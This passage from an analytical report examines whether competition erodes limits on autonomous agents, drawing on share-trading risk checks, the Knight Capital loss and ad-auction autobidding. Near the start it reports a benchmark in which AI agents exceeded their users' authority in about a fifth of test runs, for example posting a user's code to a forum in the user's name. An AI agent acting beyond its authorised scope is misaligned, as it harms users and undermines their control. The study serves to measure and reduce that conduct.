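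OpenAI gave up months of sales, or at least risked doing so, in one of the most competitive industries in the world. On premise 3 alone, that would be surprising. The company's own losses may explain it, because the summer's incidents had exposed it to claims, investigations and angry customers. The defect also made the model a worse product, since an agent that ignores its authorised scope, such as a spending cap, is hard to sell to a careful business.

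These decisions don't directly show that deployers' limits are stable, because a pause in training restricts what a developer builds and tests, and a delayed release can end. To assess the argument about competition, it would be useful to see what OpenAI does if a rival sells a similar model first.

### Whether agents keep to limits set in words

OpenAI's internal tests covered one model, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem across several in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions went beyond the instruction. In one, a user asks for help with a code error and allows the agent to consult an online forum, but the agent posts the user's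 code there in the user's name.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort level and framework. The rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures in their instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

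The 19.2% rate comes from runs in a test environment and isn't an estimate of how often agents on the market overstep. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from known failures, which probably raises the rate, and counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, which lowers it. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the figure applies to limits that exist only in the wording of a request. Many firms rely on such wording, but the banks put passwords out of reach.

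The more important finding for premise 3 is that task completion was unrelated to staying within authority across the 24 combinations. The model GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the highest rate of overstepping. A customer who judges agents by completed work would see little difference between GLM 5.3 and a rival that completes the same share of its tasks but oversteps less. Competition on completed work alone doesn't reward developers for building agents that stay within their limits, but it doesn't favour overstepping either.

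Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. Asking may have kept them within bounds, or those runs may have been safer for other reasons. The simulated user in these tests also refused every unauthorised proposal, while a real user who approves 97% of requests would stop far fewer. Asking rarely, and about choices that matter, might keep some of the benefit, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they saw.

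### Companies under pressure and what experts expect

It is hard to tell from deployers' settings why firms chose them. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all published responsible-AI principles and set up review processes, but that these often had little power to delay or change a product when the company was in a hurry. He calls this "ethics suppression", in which oversight exists on paper but loses its influence without anyone having to reject it. In this report's terms, the stated limit stays in place while the effective limit weakens.

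Frimpong worked alone from public documents, including published complaints by former employees, and interviewed nobody. He selected four companies that had both competitive pressure and known ethics controversies. Without a company under little pressure for comparison, the cases can't show that pressure caused the weakening. Some of his sources on Google date from 2019 to 2021, before the race that followed ChatGPT. The Microsoft case had little visible conflict, but he treats it as support because the company faced the same pressures. The study makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

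*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Nobody has checked these average opinions against outcomes.

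The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. A shop that drops an approval requirement to keep up with a rival falls outside that definition, unless its agent's developer made the change. The result is therefore more relevant to developers' defaults and release decisions than to Alder's spending cap.

Experts also estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies would cut this risk's chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%. That is a drop of more than half, compared with a little over two-fifths for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting estimates have more room to fall, but those two risks started higher than this one. Each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be, so the survey doesn't show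 which ones they thought would slow a race.

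## Automated trading: limits removed for speed, then restored by rule

Competition removed a safety limit from US share trading. By 2009, many brokers let clients' trading programs skip an automatic check on their orders because the check slowed the programs down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, then required every broker to apply such a check. Trading programs are simpler than the agents that Alder and Birch run, but like those agents they take series of actions towards a goal, spend real money and compete directly with one another. All five premises of the argument about competition seem to have held in this market until the SEC's rule made the last one false.

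### What a check does and what it costs

By law, only registered broker-dealers (firms that trade shares for clients or for themselves) can be members of a US exchange. Everyone else sends orders under a member's identification code, and that member is legally responsible for them. A pre-trade risk check is software that examines each order before it reaches the exchange and rejects it if, for example, its price is too far from the market price, its size exceeds a maximum or it would take the client's total exposure over a credit limit. Such a check is a scope limit that software enforces, so orders don't have to wait for a person to review them.

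It still takes time, though very little. Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, put a typical set of checks at about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second). Lee worked at Aite Group, a consultancy that studied how clients reached US exchanges, and he gave these delays for the three usual routes:

| Route to the exchange | Broker's checks before the trade | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Through the broker's own systems | Yes | 4,000 to 8,000 microseconds |
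| From a computer beside the exchange, with filters | Yes | 550 to 750 microseconds |
| The same, without filters | No | 250 to 350 microseconds |

The checks account for only about a third of the gap between the last two routes, so the filtered route must have had other delays.

A delay too short for a shopper to notice can cost a trading firm money. Clark explains in *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, that a firm offering to buy or sell at a stated price risks leaving the offer in place after the market has moved. A faster firm can withdraw its own offers in time and trade against the offers that slower firms haven't yet withdrawn. A firm's speed is therefore good enough only if no rival is faster.

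### Naked access

Some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's code, bypassing the broker's systems. The industry called this sponsored access, and described it as "unfiltered" or "naked" if nobody filtered the orders before they arrived. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 release that adopted the new rule, the SEC noted that a broker offering naked access might not know what its client was trading. Some brokers simply relied on the client's assurance that it had its own controls.

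The SEC cited a press report of an Aite estimate that naked access made up 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market. One broker put the share between 10% and 38%, so the widely quoted figure is at the top of an uncertain range. Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009), a blog post that quotes Reuters, puts Aite's 2005 figure at 9%.

Part of this growth came from algorithmic traders taking a larger share of the market. Clark cites another consultancy's estimate that algorithmic trading rose from 30% of US share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. If all naked access was algorithmic, it carried 30% of algorithmic volume in 2005 and 54% in 2009. Had that proportion stayed at 30%, naked access would have reached 21% of the market. So roughly 12 of the 29 percentage points of growth came from algorithmic traders displacing others, and 17 came from algorithmic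 traders switching to naked access. The estimates come from two different firms, so this split is only a guide, but it suggests that naked access spread through both replacement and imitation.

Brokers that kept the checks offered slower access. Lee wrote that filtered access also tended to cost clients more, which favoured brokers who offered unfiltered access. Besides speed, clients wanted direct access for its lower fees and to keep their strategies confidential. The SEC knew of brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of its risks, and it warned that competition could force them to offer it. The evidence that cautious brokers lost business is indirect, since it rests on prices, speeds and the growth of naked access, not on counts of departing clients. But WatersTechnology's *American Financial Technology Awards* reported that one cautious firm, Lime Brokerage, grew more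 worried in 2009 as more brokers offered naked access.

Firms also dropped limits that protected their own money. In February 2008 the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader placed orders outside business hours. According to Clark, one of the failures was that the firm had removed trade limits to speed up trading.

The SEC calculated that an unchecked program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. The broker whose code was on those orders would be responsible for them, and if it couldn't pay, the losses could spread to the firms it traded with. Like the firm in the earlier calculation of private and external loss, a broker had much more reason to worry about its own losses than about those it might cause other firms.

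### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- **Limit exposure.** The broker sets a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for its own trading, and its software rejects any order that would go over them.
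- **Stop errors.** The software rejects orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
- **Stop unlawful orders.** The software rejects orders that break rules on trading halts, for example, or that involve shares the client may not trade.
- **Keep watch.** Only people whom the broker has authorised can use the trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately.

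The software must count orders as they go in rather than wait for them to result in trades, because a fast program could otherwise run up a large exposure before the first trades were reported. But some traders cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers count only part of an order's value, based on how likely it is to be executed, provided they keep testing the model that estimates that likelihood.

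The rule also deals with the problem Birch created by splitting one buying agent into eight, each with its own £5,000 gate. A broker may check a client's credit separately at each exchange, but the separate limits must add up to no more than the client's total. In the SEC's example, a client with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker can't raise one of these limits even if the client has left another unused.

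The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from another company, but not from the client or its affiliates, and only the broker's own staff may change the settings. The SEC reasoned that a client in charge of its own checks would be policing itself. The only exception is for a client that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry out a particular check. Every year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

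Before the rule, a client who disliked waiting for checks could move to a broker that had none. The rule required every broker to check, so moving would no longer help. The SEC could stop unchecked orders from reaching an exchange because all orders to an exchange go through a member. It imposed a matching duty on operators of private trading systems that admit clients who aren't brokers. It also applied the rule to brokers' own trading, so a broker couldn't give itself a faster route than its clients had. Wedbush Securities, which commented on the proposal, argued that putting filters on every order would remove the difference in speed and so encourage firms to use them.

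Brokers still competed on how fast their checks ran. On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime Brokerage (2010) claimed that its full set of checks added less than 10 microseconds, compared with the industry average of 125 reported by Lee. Lime had campaigned for the ban, which would also deprive its less careful rivals of their advantage. The claim is an advertisement, but it shows that brokers had some room to speed up the checks instead of removing them.

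The SEC accepted that the rule would slow trading, might reduce volume and could drive some small brokers out of business. It estimated the ongoing cost at $112.9 million a year for 1,375 brokers, or about $82,000 each. Several brokers thought this far too low, and three put the cost of technology alone at between $500,000 and more than $2 million. Clark had also warned that limits in one country might send traders to another. Industry bodies asked for more time to build the checks on credit and capital (Federal Register, 2011), and the SEC moved the deadline for some requirements from July to November 2011.

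The rule has lasted, and the SEC was still collecting records under it in July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, applies the rule to crypto assets that count as securities.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect, a software error cost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

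The error began in a system that split clients' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The system still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had kept a running count of the shares it bought or sold, so that it would stop when it had filled the client's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and never tested whether the old code still worked without it.

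In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace the old code and was activated by the same switch. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old code. With no working count, the code kept sending orders for clients whose orders it had already filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 client orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have.

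Between about 8 a.m. and the market opening at 9.30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the losses started, the technology team tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old code there too and made things worse.

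Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, so the faulty program could keep trading until someone turned it off. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person watching a screen, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight built up about $6.65 billion in positions over 45 minutes, or $148 million a minute if the pace was steady. At that pace, a connected firm-wide cap of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

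### Why neither the loss nor the rule prevented it

Premise 4 is that a deployer doesn't bear enough of the risk to hold back, but Knight bore a great deal of it. Its loss caused trouble with its regulatory capital, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm. Knight's trades also affected outsiders by helping to move some share prices by more than 10%, although some of the people who traded with Knight gained.

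Even so, a large private loss deters a firm only if its managers think the loss could happen. When Knight prepared for the rule in 2011, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it didn't ask what would happen if the order-splitting system went wrong. That October, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send faulty orders in some other way.

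Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that Knight left out these controls to gain speed. The SEC described neglect, and having a second technician check the servers would have taken little effort. Knight is therefore weak evidence that competition wears limits away, and better evidence about what a rule can do. The Market Access Rule removed a broker's commercial reason for skipping checks, but it couldn't ensure that the checks were good. Knight was in breach for over a year before the accident. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting mistake, and that he and the senior staff who reported to him believed Knight was following the rule.

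The SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. This was the commission's first enforcement action under the rule, and it came only after the harm. Lime, presumably the same broker that had campaigned for the ban, also fell short of the rule. In a later disciplinary case, Nasdaq recorded that the firm lacked adequate controls against erroneous orders and orders above credit limits.

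### The race that continued

The rule removed one way of gaining speed, but trading firms went on competing for it in other ways. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that follow the same index of US shares, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other should follow, and for a moment a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. In 2005 the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, yet the profit from each one had hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to capture these profits, which were worth about $75 million a year for this pair of products alone.

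Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured such races directly. They used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts missing from ordinary market data. Each of the largest UK shares had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest price step the exchange allowed, but the researchers estimated the total at around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They also estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, excluding fees, by 17%.

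Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds, so even a check as quick as the one Lime advertised could decide who won. Better technology alone would therefore probably not have kept the checks in place if some brokers had remained free to skip them.

Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed the design of the market, in which an exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive, so being first by a millionth of a second is as good as being first by a minute. They proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, with everyone in the auction trading at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than another would then have an advantage only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds or so before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise both firms would get their orders in and have to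 compete on price.

Batch auctions would also have weakened the case for naked access. Skipping a 125-microsecond check would help a client only about once in every 800 pieces of news, so few clients would have had reason to leave a broker that insisted on it. The SEC made all brokers bear the same delay, whereas batch auctions would remove nearly all the benefit of avoiding it. However, many exchanges offer trading firms space for their computers next to the exchange's own. That service would be worth less if speed stopped mattering, so these exchanges have some reason to keep speed important.

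### How far trading resembles other agents

Gwern used high-frequency trading to show how a human overseer holds back a fast machine. Naked access is a more extreme case, because the check that clients avoided was automatic and took less than a thousandth of a second. Competition can remove even a limit that barely affects performance if the task rewards tiny differences, but few tasks do. If Alder's purchasing agent waited 125 microseconds for a spending check before each order, the kettles would still arrive on the same day. Its pricing agent competes more directly with Birch's, but customers don't buy kettles within microseconds of a price change.

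Trading is also evidence against the claim that competition lengthens time horizons, because there it shortened them. As opportunities shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, the fastest programs won, and a program that reacts to a price jump within microseconds doesn't need to plan for next year. The firm and its staff kept the long-range decisions, such as where to put computers and how much to spend on faster connections. Barak and Edelman described this arrangement, in which people set the strategy and short-term AI does the rest. Competition could lengthen horizons in markets that reward decisions whose results take months to appear, but trading shows that it has no built-in tendency to do so.

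Short time horizons did little to limit losses. Clark reports that in 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee switched on a program he had nothing to do with, and that the firm took 47 minutes to find out. At Knight, too, the loss depended more on the size of the position than on how far ahead the program looked.

High-speed trading firms have strong reasons to keep their own position limits, and naked access didn't require them to give these up. Defenders of the practice told Lee that clients typically ran their own sophisticated checks before trading. Competition mainly removed the second check, which protected the broker and the rest of the market when a client's own controls failed. That fits the expectation that limits protecting a deployer's own money last longer than limits protecting other people, although MF Global dropped limits that protected its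 own money.

Several features of share trading made the lost limit unusually easy to restore. Trading losses are measured in money and usually appear within minutes, and the broker's code on each order identifies who is responsible. Software can also tell for certain whether an order exceeds $200,000. By contrast, if a general AI agent sends a customer's private details to the wrong supplier, the harm may surface months later and has no agreed monetary value, and judging beforehand whether a message oversteps is harder than checking the size of an order. General agents also have no single point of entry like the exchange. They act through email, websites, payment systems and other firms' software, so a regulator that wanted every action checked in advance would first have to decide who should run the checks.

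## Advertising auctions: from manual bids to campaigns run by software

Search advertising has a single point of entry, which general AI agents lack. Every ad on a results page passes through an auction that the search engine runs, so the search engine can change the rules for all advertisers at once. Search engines did so in the early 2000s, after bidding software had made the first kind of auction unstable. They and other advertising platforms now also supply bidding software, and advertisers have let it make more and more of their decisions. Competition between advertisers may explain this, but so may the power of the platforms.

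### How a search auction works

When someone searches for "kettle", the search engine shows a few ads near the ordinary results. Shops such as Alder have told it in advance how much they would pay for a click. It ranks the ads by bid, with the highest at the top, where ads usually get the most clicks. Google also weights each bid by a quality score, which partly reflects how often people click on the ad. An advertiser can change its bid at any time and pays only when someone clicks.

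An ad's position depends on how its bid compares with rival bids. A bid of £1 gets Alder the top position when Birch bids 90p and the second position when Birch bids £1.10. If both shops double their bids, the order stays the same.

### Bids that climbed by a cent

In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began to auction clicks on search ads, and each advertiser paid what it had bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) uses an example to show why this was unstable. A page has two ad positions, which get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

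The third advertiser won't bid more than $2, so the second bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The first then bids $2.02 to take the top position, the second bids $2.03, the first bids $2.04, and so on. The second advertiser makes more at the top than in the lower position as long as it pays no more than $3.00 a click. At $3.01, it would make 200 × ($4 − $3.01) = $198 an hour at the top, compared with 100 × ($4 − $2.01) = $199 in the lower position. So when the first advertiser bids $3.00, the second drops back to $2.01, the first follows it down to $2.02, and the bids start to rise again.

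Advertisers who can change their bids faster have an advantage. Suppose the first advertiser has a robot that changes its bid immediately, while the others change theirs by hand once a day. If the second advertiser bids $2.03, the robot bids $2.04, and the second advertiser pays more for the same position, so it does best to stay at $2.01. The first advertiser then keeps the top position for $2.02 and makes about $1,596 an hour, while the search engine collects only $605.

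The second advertiser can buy a robot too, and then neither has the advantage and both have paid for software. Both have also stopped deciding on individual bids, but they still set the highest price their robots may offer, so they have given up something like an approval gate and kept a spending limit.

### What Overture's records show

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found these climbs and collapses in Overture's data, which covered every bid on 1,000 leading keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. Overture supplied a bidding robot. An advertiser entered its maximum price, and the robot raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best position it could within that limit. The robot also lowered a bid when a smaller one would hold the same position, so if an advertiser was paying 80 cents for the top position and the next bid was 60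 cents, it cut the bid to 61 cents.

When two advertisers used bidding robots on the same keyword, their bids rose slowly and fell suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. This pattern appeared on most keywords most of the time. It wasted advertising space because the advertiser that valued the top position most held it only about half the time, or less when more than two advertisers competed.

It is less clear whether the bidding wars cost Overture money, but any loss seems to have been mainly on crowded keywords. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser the value its presence takes from the others. On the average keyword, that auction would have brought in only 66% of Overture's actual revenue, but on keywords averaging at least ten bidders, it would have brought in 7% more. Both estimates are probably too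 low, because they treat each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click to that advertiser, and the true value may have been higher.

### Paying the next bid down

In February 2002, Google introduced a different payment rule, under which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below, usually plus a cent. In the example, if all three bid what a click is worth to them, the first pays about $4 a click and the second about $2. The first could cut its bid from $10 to $4.50 without paying any less, so it has no reason to keep its bid a cent above its rival's. The search engine collects $1,000 an hour, compared with $605 when one advertiser had the only robot. Overture later adopted the same rule.

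The new rule weakened the race among advertisers by making speed less valuable, as batch auctions do in share trading, without banning fast software. No regulator required it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that competition between search engines helped them fix a bad design quickly, whereas the system that matches US medical graduates to hospitals improved much more slowly.

Honest bidding wasn't always the best choice under this rule. Suppose the two positions get 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If everyone bids honestly, the first advertiser earns ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids only $3, it drops to the second position but earns ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592. An advertiser can also raise its bid to just below the one above it, which costs it nothing and makes its rival pay more. The industry calls this jamming. *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (Gabbard, Kulesza and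 colleagues, 2007) found significantly more of it in real auctions than models with independent bids predicted. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction would have made honest bidding best whatever others did, but it is hard to explain to advertisers, and it brings in less money if they don't change their bids.

Software went on competing under the new rule. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes. On both Google and Yahoo!, which by then owned Overture, the median top ad held its position for 14 minutes. Whenever one company's ad for "arthritis" on Google lost the top position, it regained it by the next check or soon after, which suggests that a fast bidding robot was competing with a slow one. The researchers couldn't see the bids, so some changes may have had technical causes. The results varied widely, and one ad stayed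 at the top for "car rent" on Yahoo! throughout the study.

Yahoo! also limited how often bidding software could change a bid, but not how often people could change one by hand. Yahoo! enforced this limit, so no advertiser could gain an edge by dropping it.

### Giving the platform's agent a target

With automatic bidding, the advertiser gives the platform a goal and one or more limits instead of setting a price for each keyword, and the platform's agent chooses a bid for every search. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) describes the main kinds of limit, which are a budget, a maximum average cost per sale and a required return on spending. In Google's app campaigns, advertisers already chose no keywords or audiences and only set targets such as the cost per installation.

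Aggarwal and colleagues, who worked at Google, derived how such an agent should bid. Let *v* be the number of sales it expects from a click, such as 0.05 for a 5% chance. If the only limit is an average cost of *T* per sale, the best bid is

*v*(*T* + 1/*α*)

where *α* is a positive number that is larger when the limit is harder to meet. With a target of £10, Alder's agent therefore bids more than 50p for a click with a 5% chance of a sale. It can afford to, because the price is usually lower than the bid and the target applies only to the average. The formula is best only in auctions where a bidder seeking profit would bid honestly.

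A limit on the average advertising cost per sale lets an agent buy some sales for more than the limit. Suppose Alder makes £12 on each kettle before advertising and sets an average target of £10 per sale. Its agent can buy ten sales at £4 each and ten more at £15, for an average of £9.50. Alder makes £80 on the first ten and loses £30 on the others. An employee who never paid more than £10 for a sale would have stopped after the first ten. The agent's task is to get as many sales as the limit allows, while Alder's aim is to make a profit. This resembles strategic delegation, except that the platform designed the mandate and Alder only chose the number.

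Aggarwal and colleagues also asked how well ads reach the advertisers that value them most when every advertiser uses such an agent. They proved that the total value is at least half of what a central planner could achieve. To illustrate their worst case, suppose one search is worth £11 to Alder and £100 to Birch, and another is worth £90 to Alder and nothing to Birch. Each agent may spend up to £1 for every £1 of value it wins. Alder's agent wins the second search for free, so it can pay £100.50 for the first and stay within its limit. Birch's agent can't pay that much without exceeding its own. The two searches produce £101 of value instead of a possible £190, and more extreme numbers bring the proportion closer to half.

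### When a smaller budget wins more

An advertiser doesn't have to tell the agent its true limit. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, asked whether an advertiser can gain by lying. In their example, two advertisers, here called Alder and Birch, have true budgets of £20 and £49 and compete for four searches. The winner of each search pays the other's bid. Each agent sets its bids by multiplying the value of every search by a single number. An outcome is stable if neither agent can afford to win more.

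| Search | Worth to Alder | Worth to Birch | Bids if Alder reports £20 (Alder, Birch) | Bids if Alder reports £10 (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2.10 | £1 | **£1.47**, £0.91 | **£2.10**, £0.22 |
| B | £40 | £20 | **£28.00**, £18.20 | **£40.00**, £4.35 |
| C | £30 | £25 | £21.00, **£22.75** | **£30.00**, £5.43 |
| D | £20 | £100 | £14.00, **£91.00** | £20.00, **£21.74** |

The winning bids are in bold. Alder wins A and B for £19.11 when it reports its true budget. If it reports half as much, it wins A, B and C for £10, and the value of the searches it wins rises from £42.10 to £72.10. Birch can't take C back, because C and D together would cost it £50.

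Alder's gain comes from stating a tighter limit. Each shop's bids set the prices the other pays, and with a limit of £10 Alder's agent can no longer pay for the first outcome, so the agents have to settle on another. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that Alder can then end up only with A, B and C, but a worse result also seems possible with their numbers. If Alder's agent bids 0.54 times value and Birch's bids 1.1 times value, Alder wins only A, Birch spends £48.60 on the other three, and neither can afford more. The better outcome was also stable when Alder told the truth, so lying helps Alder only if the agents would otherwise have settled on the first outcome and lying moves them to the better one.

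They also prove that, in a market with a very large number of small searches, both pay-your-bid auctions and auctions in which the winner pays the next-highest bid can sometimes reward an advertiser for misreporting its limit. But with two advertisers on budgets, there is always another stable outcome in which a larger budget wins more. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) treats the existence of more than one stable outcome as a significant obstacle even to defining when advertisers benefit from reporting honestly. The incentive to misreport should also be weak when advertisers value searches in similar ways and compete hard for all of them.

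The answer changes in a pay-your-bid auction if every agent must use the uniform rule, which multiplies all values by the same number. There is then only one stable outcome. If Alder reports a larger budget, no agent's multiplier falls, so prices stay the same or rise, and rivals can't win anything they didn't win before. Alder therefore never loses by reporting its whole budget. An agent with more freedom could bid better in such an auction, so each advertiser would like to be exempt from the rule. A platform that runs all the agents can refuse, but advertisers might get round the rule by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

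The uniform rule can also be wasteful. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, reports that the rule gives the best possible result in pay-your-bid auctions when advertisers have only return targets. When they also have budgets and each search goes to a single winner, the best possible result can be worth up to *n* times as much as the rule's result, where *n* is the number of advertisers. With flexible bidding, the best possible result is worth at most twice as much as the actual one.

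### From bids to whole campaigns

Advertisers next gave up choices other than the bid. Google had already stopped letting advertisers who chose an "exact" keyword exclude close variants of it in 2014. Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, places ads across its search pages, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites from a single campaign. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some text and images, and the software chooses the searches, audiences and placements. In 2025 Google added AI Max, an option for ordinary search campaigns that finds searches beyond the advertiser's keywords and can rewrite its ads.

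Meta has moved in the same direction on Facebook and Instagram. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes tools that take over decisions about audience, placement, budget and ad content. The advertiser still supplies an objective, a total budget, a country and material for the ads. A campaign has full Advantage+ status only while all three automated settings are on.

Automation has made more work for some people who produce ads. Advertisers used to aim a fixed ad at a chosen group. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), Meta's Andromeda system, which it began to introduce in late 2024, favours advertisers who upload many different ads and let the software match them to people. One client asked an agency for 300 ads, and the agency worked out that it would need 1,000. Meta also sells tools for making them. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced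 AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) described a studio that makes several versions of one video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that an advertiser will one day need to enter only a credit card number and a business goal. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that this could happen by the end of 2026, but the media buyers who spoke to Marketing Brew in April 2026 thought it was much further off. Two months later, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) described a set of products for which advertisers would provide only context and guidance. But Advantage+, as Rijo described it in September, still gave advertisers more to do than enter a card number and a goal.

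### Who measures the returns

Platforms that sell automation also publish much of the evidence that it works. Rijo (2026), in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28*, reported that Meta would change ads already running so that a tap might open a product page inside Meta's app. Advertisers could opt out. Meta cited 3% more conversions (sales or other results the advertiser wants) in its own test of 117,700 advertisers.

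A test of that size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether an advertiser gains. Some of the extra sales may have been taken from other advertisers, in which case the gain would shrink once everyone had the feature. More conversions also don't guarantee more profit.

A deeper problem is that it is hard to tell which sales an ad caused. Suppose Alder spends £1,000 and the platform credits its ads with 100 sales, or £10 each. If 60 of those customers would have bought anyway, Alder paid £25 for each extra sale. An agent that has to keep the reported cost low will tend to show ads to such customers, because they buy readily. To find the true cost, Alder would have to compare people who could see its ads with similar people who couldn't. Marketing Brew found mixed reviews of Meta's latest tools among ad buyers, but opinions don't measure extra sales either. Premise 1,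 that loosening improves the deployer's results, therefore remains weakly supported here.

### Rivals or the platform

Rivalry between advertisers could explain the change even if the change made none of them better off. Suppose 100 clicks lead to eight sales if they come from one kind of search and two if they come from another. A sale is worth £10 to both Alder and Birch, but neither shop can tell the searches apart, so each bids 50p for every click. They share the clicks, average five sales per 100 clicks and pay £10 a sale.

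Now Birch uses the platform's agent, which can tell them apart and bids 80p for the better clicks and 20p for the others. Birch wins all the better clicks at Alder's price of 50p and gets eight sales for £6.25 each. Alder is left with two sales at £10 each. If Alder adopts the agent too, both shops return to an average of five sales at £10 each, but they now depend on software they can't inspect.

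This is the usual argument about competition, but here the platform controls each part of it. It decides what its own agent can see and what outside bidders can see, writes the auction's rules and reports the results. In share trading, the client, broker and exchange were usually separate firms, and clients could change brokers, but an advertiser that wants to reach people who search on Google has to use Google's auction. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany search results.

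The platform also has a reason to widen the agent's powers, since it earns more when advertisers spend more. An agent that seeks as many sales as its limit allows tends to spend more than one that stops when the next sale would be unprofitable.

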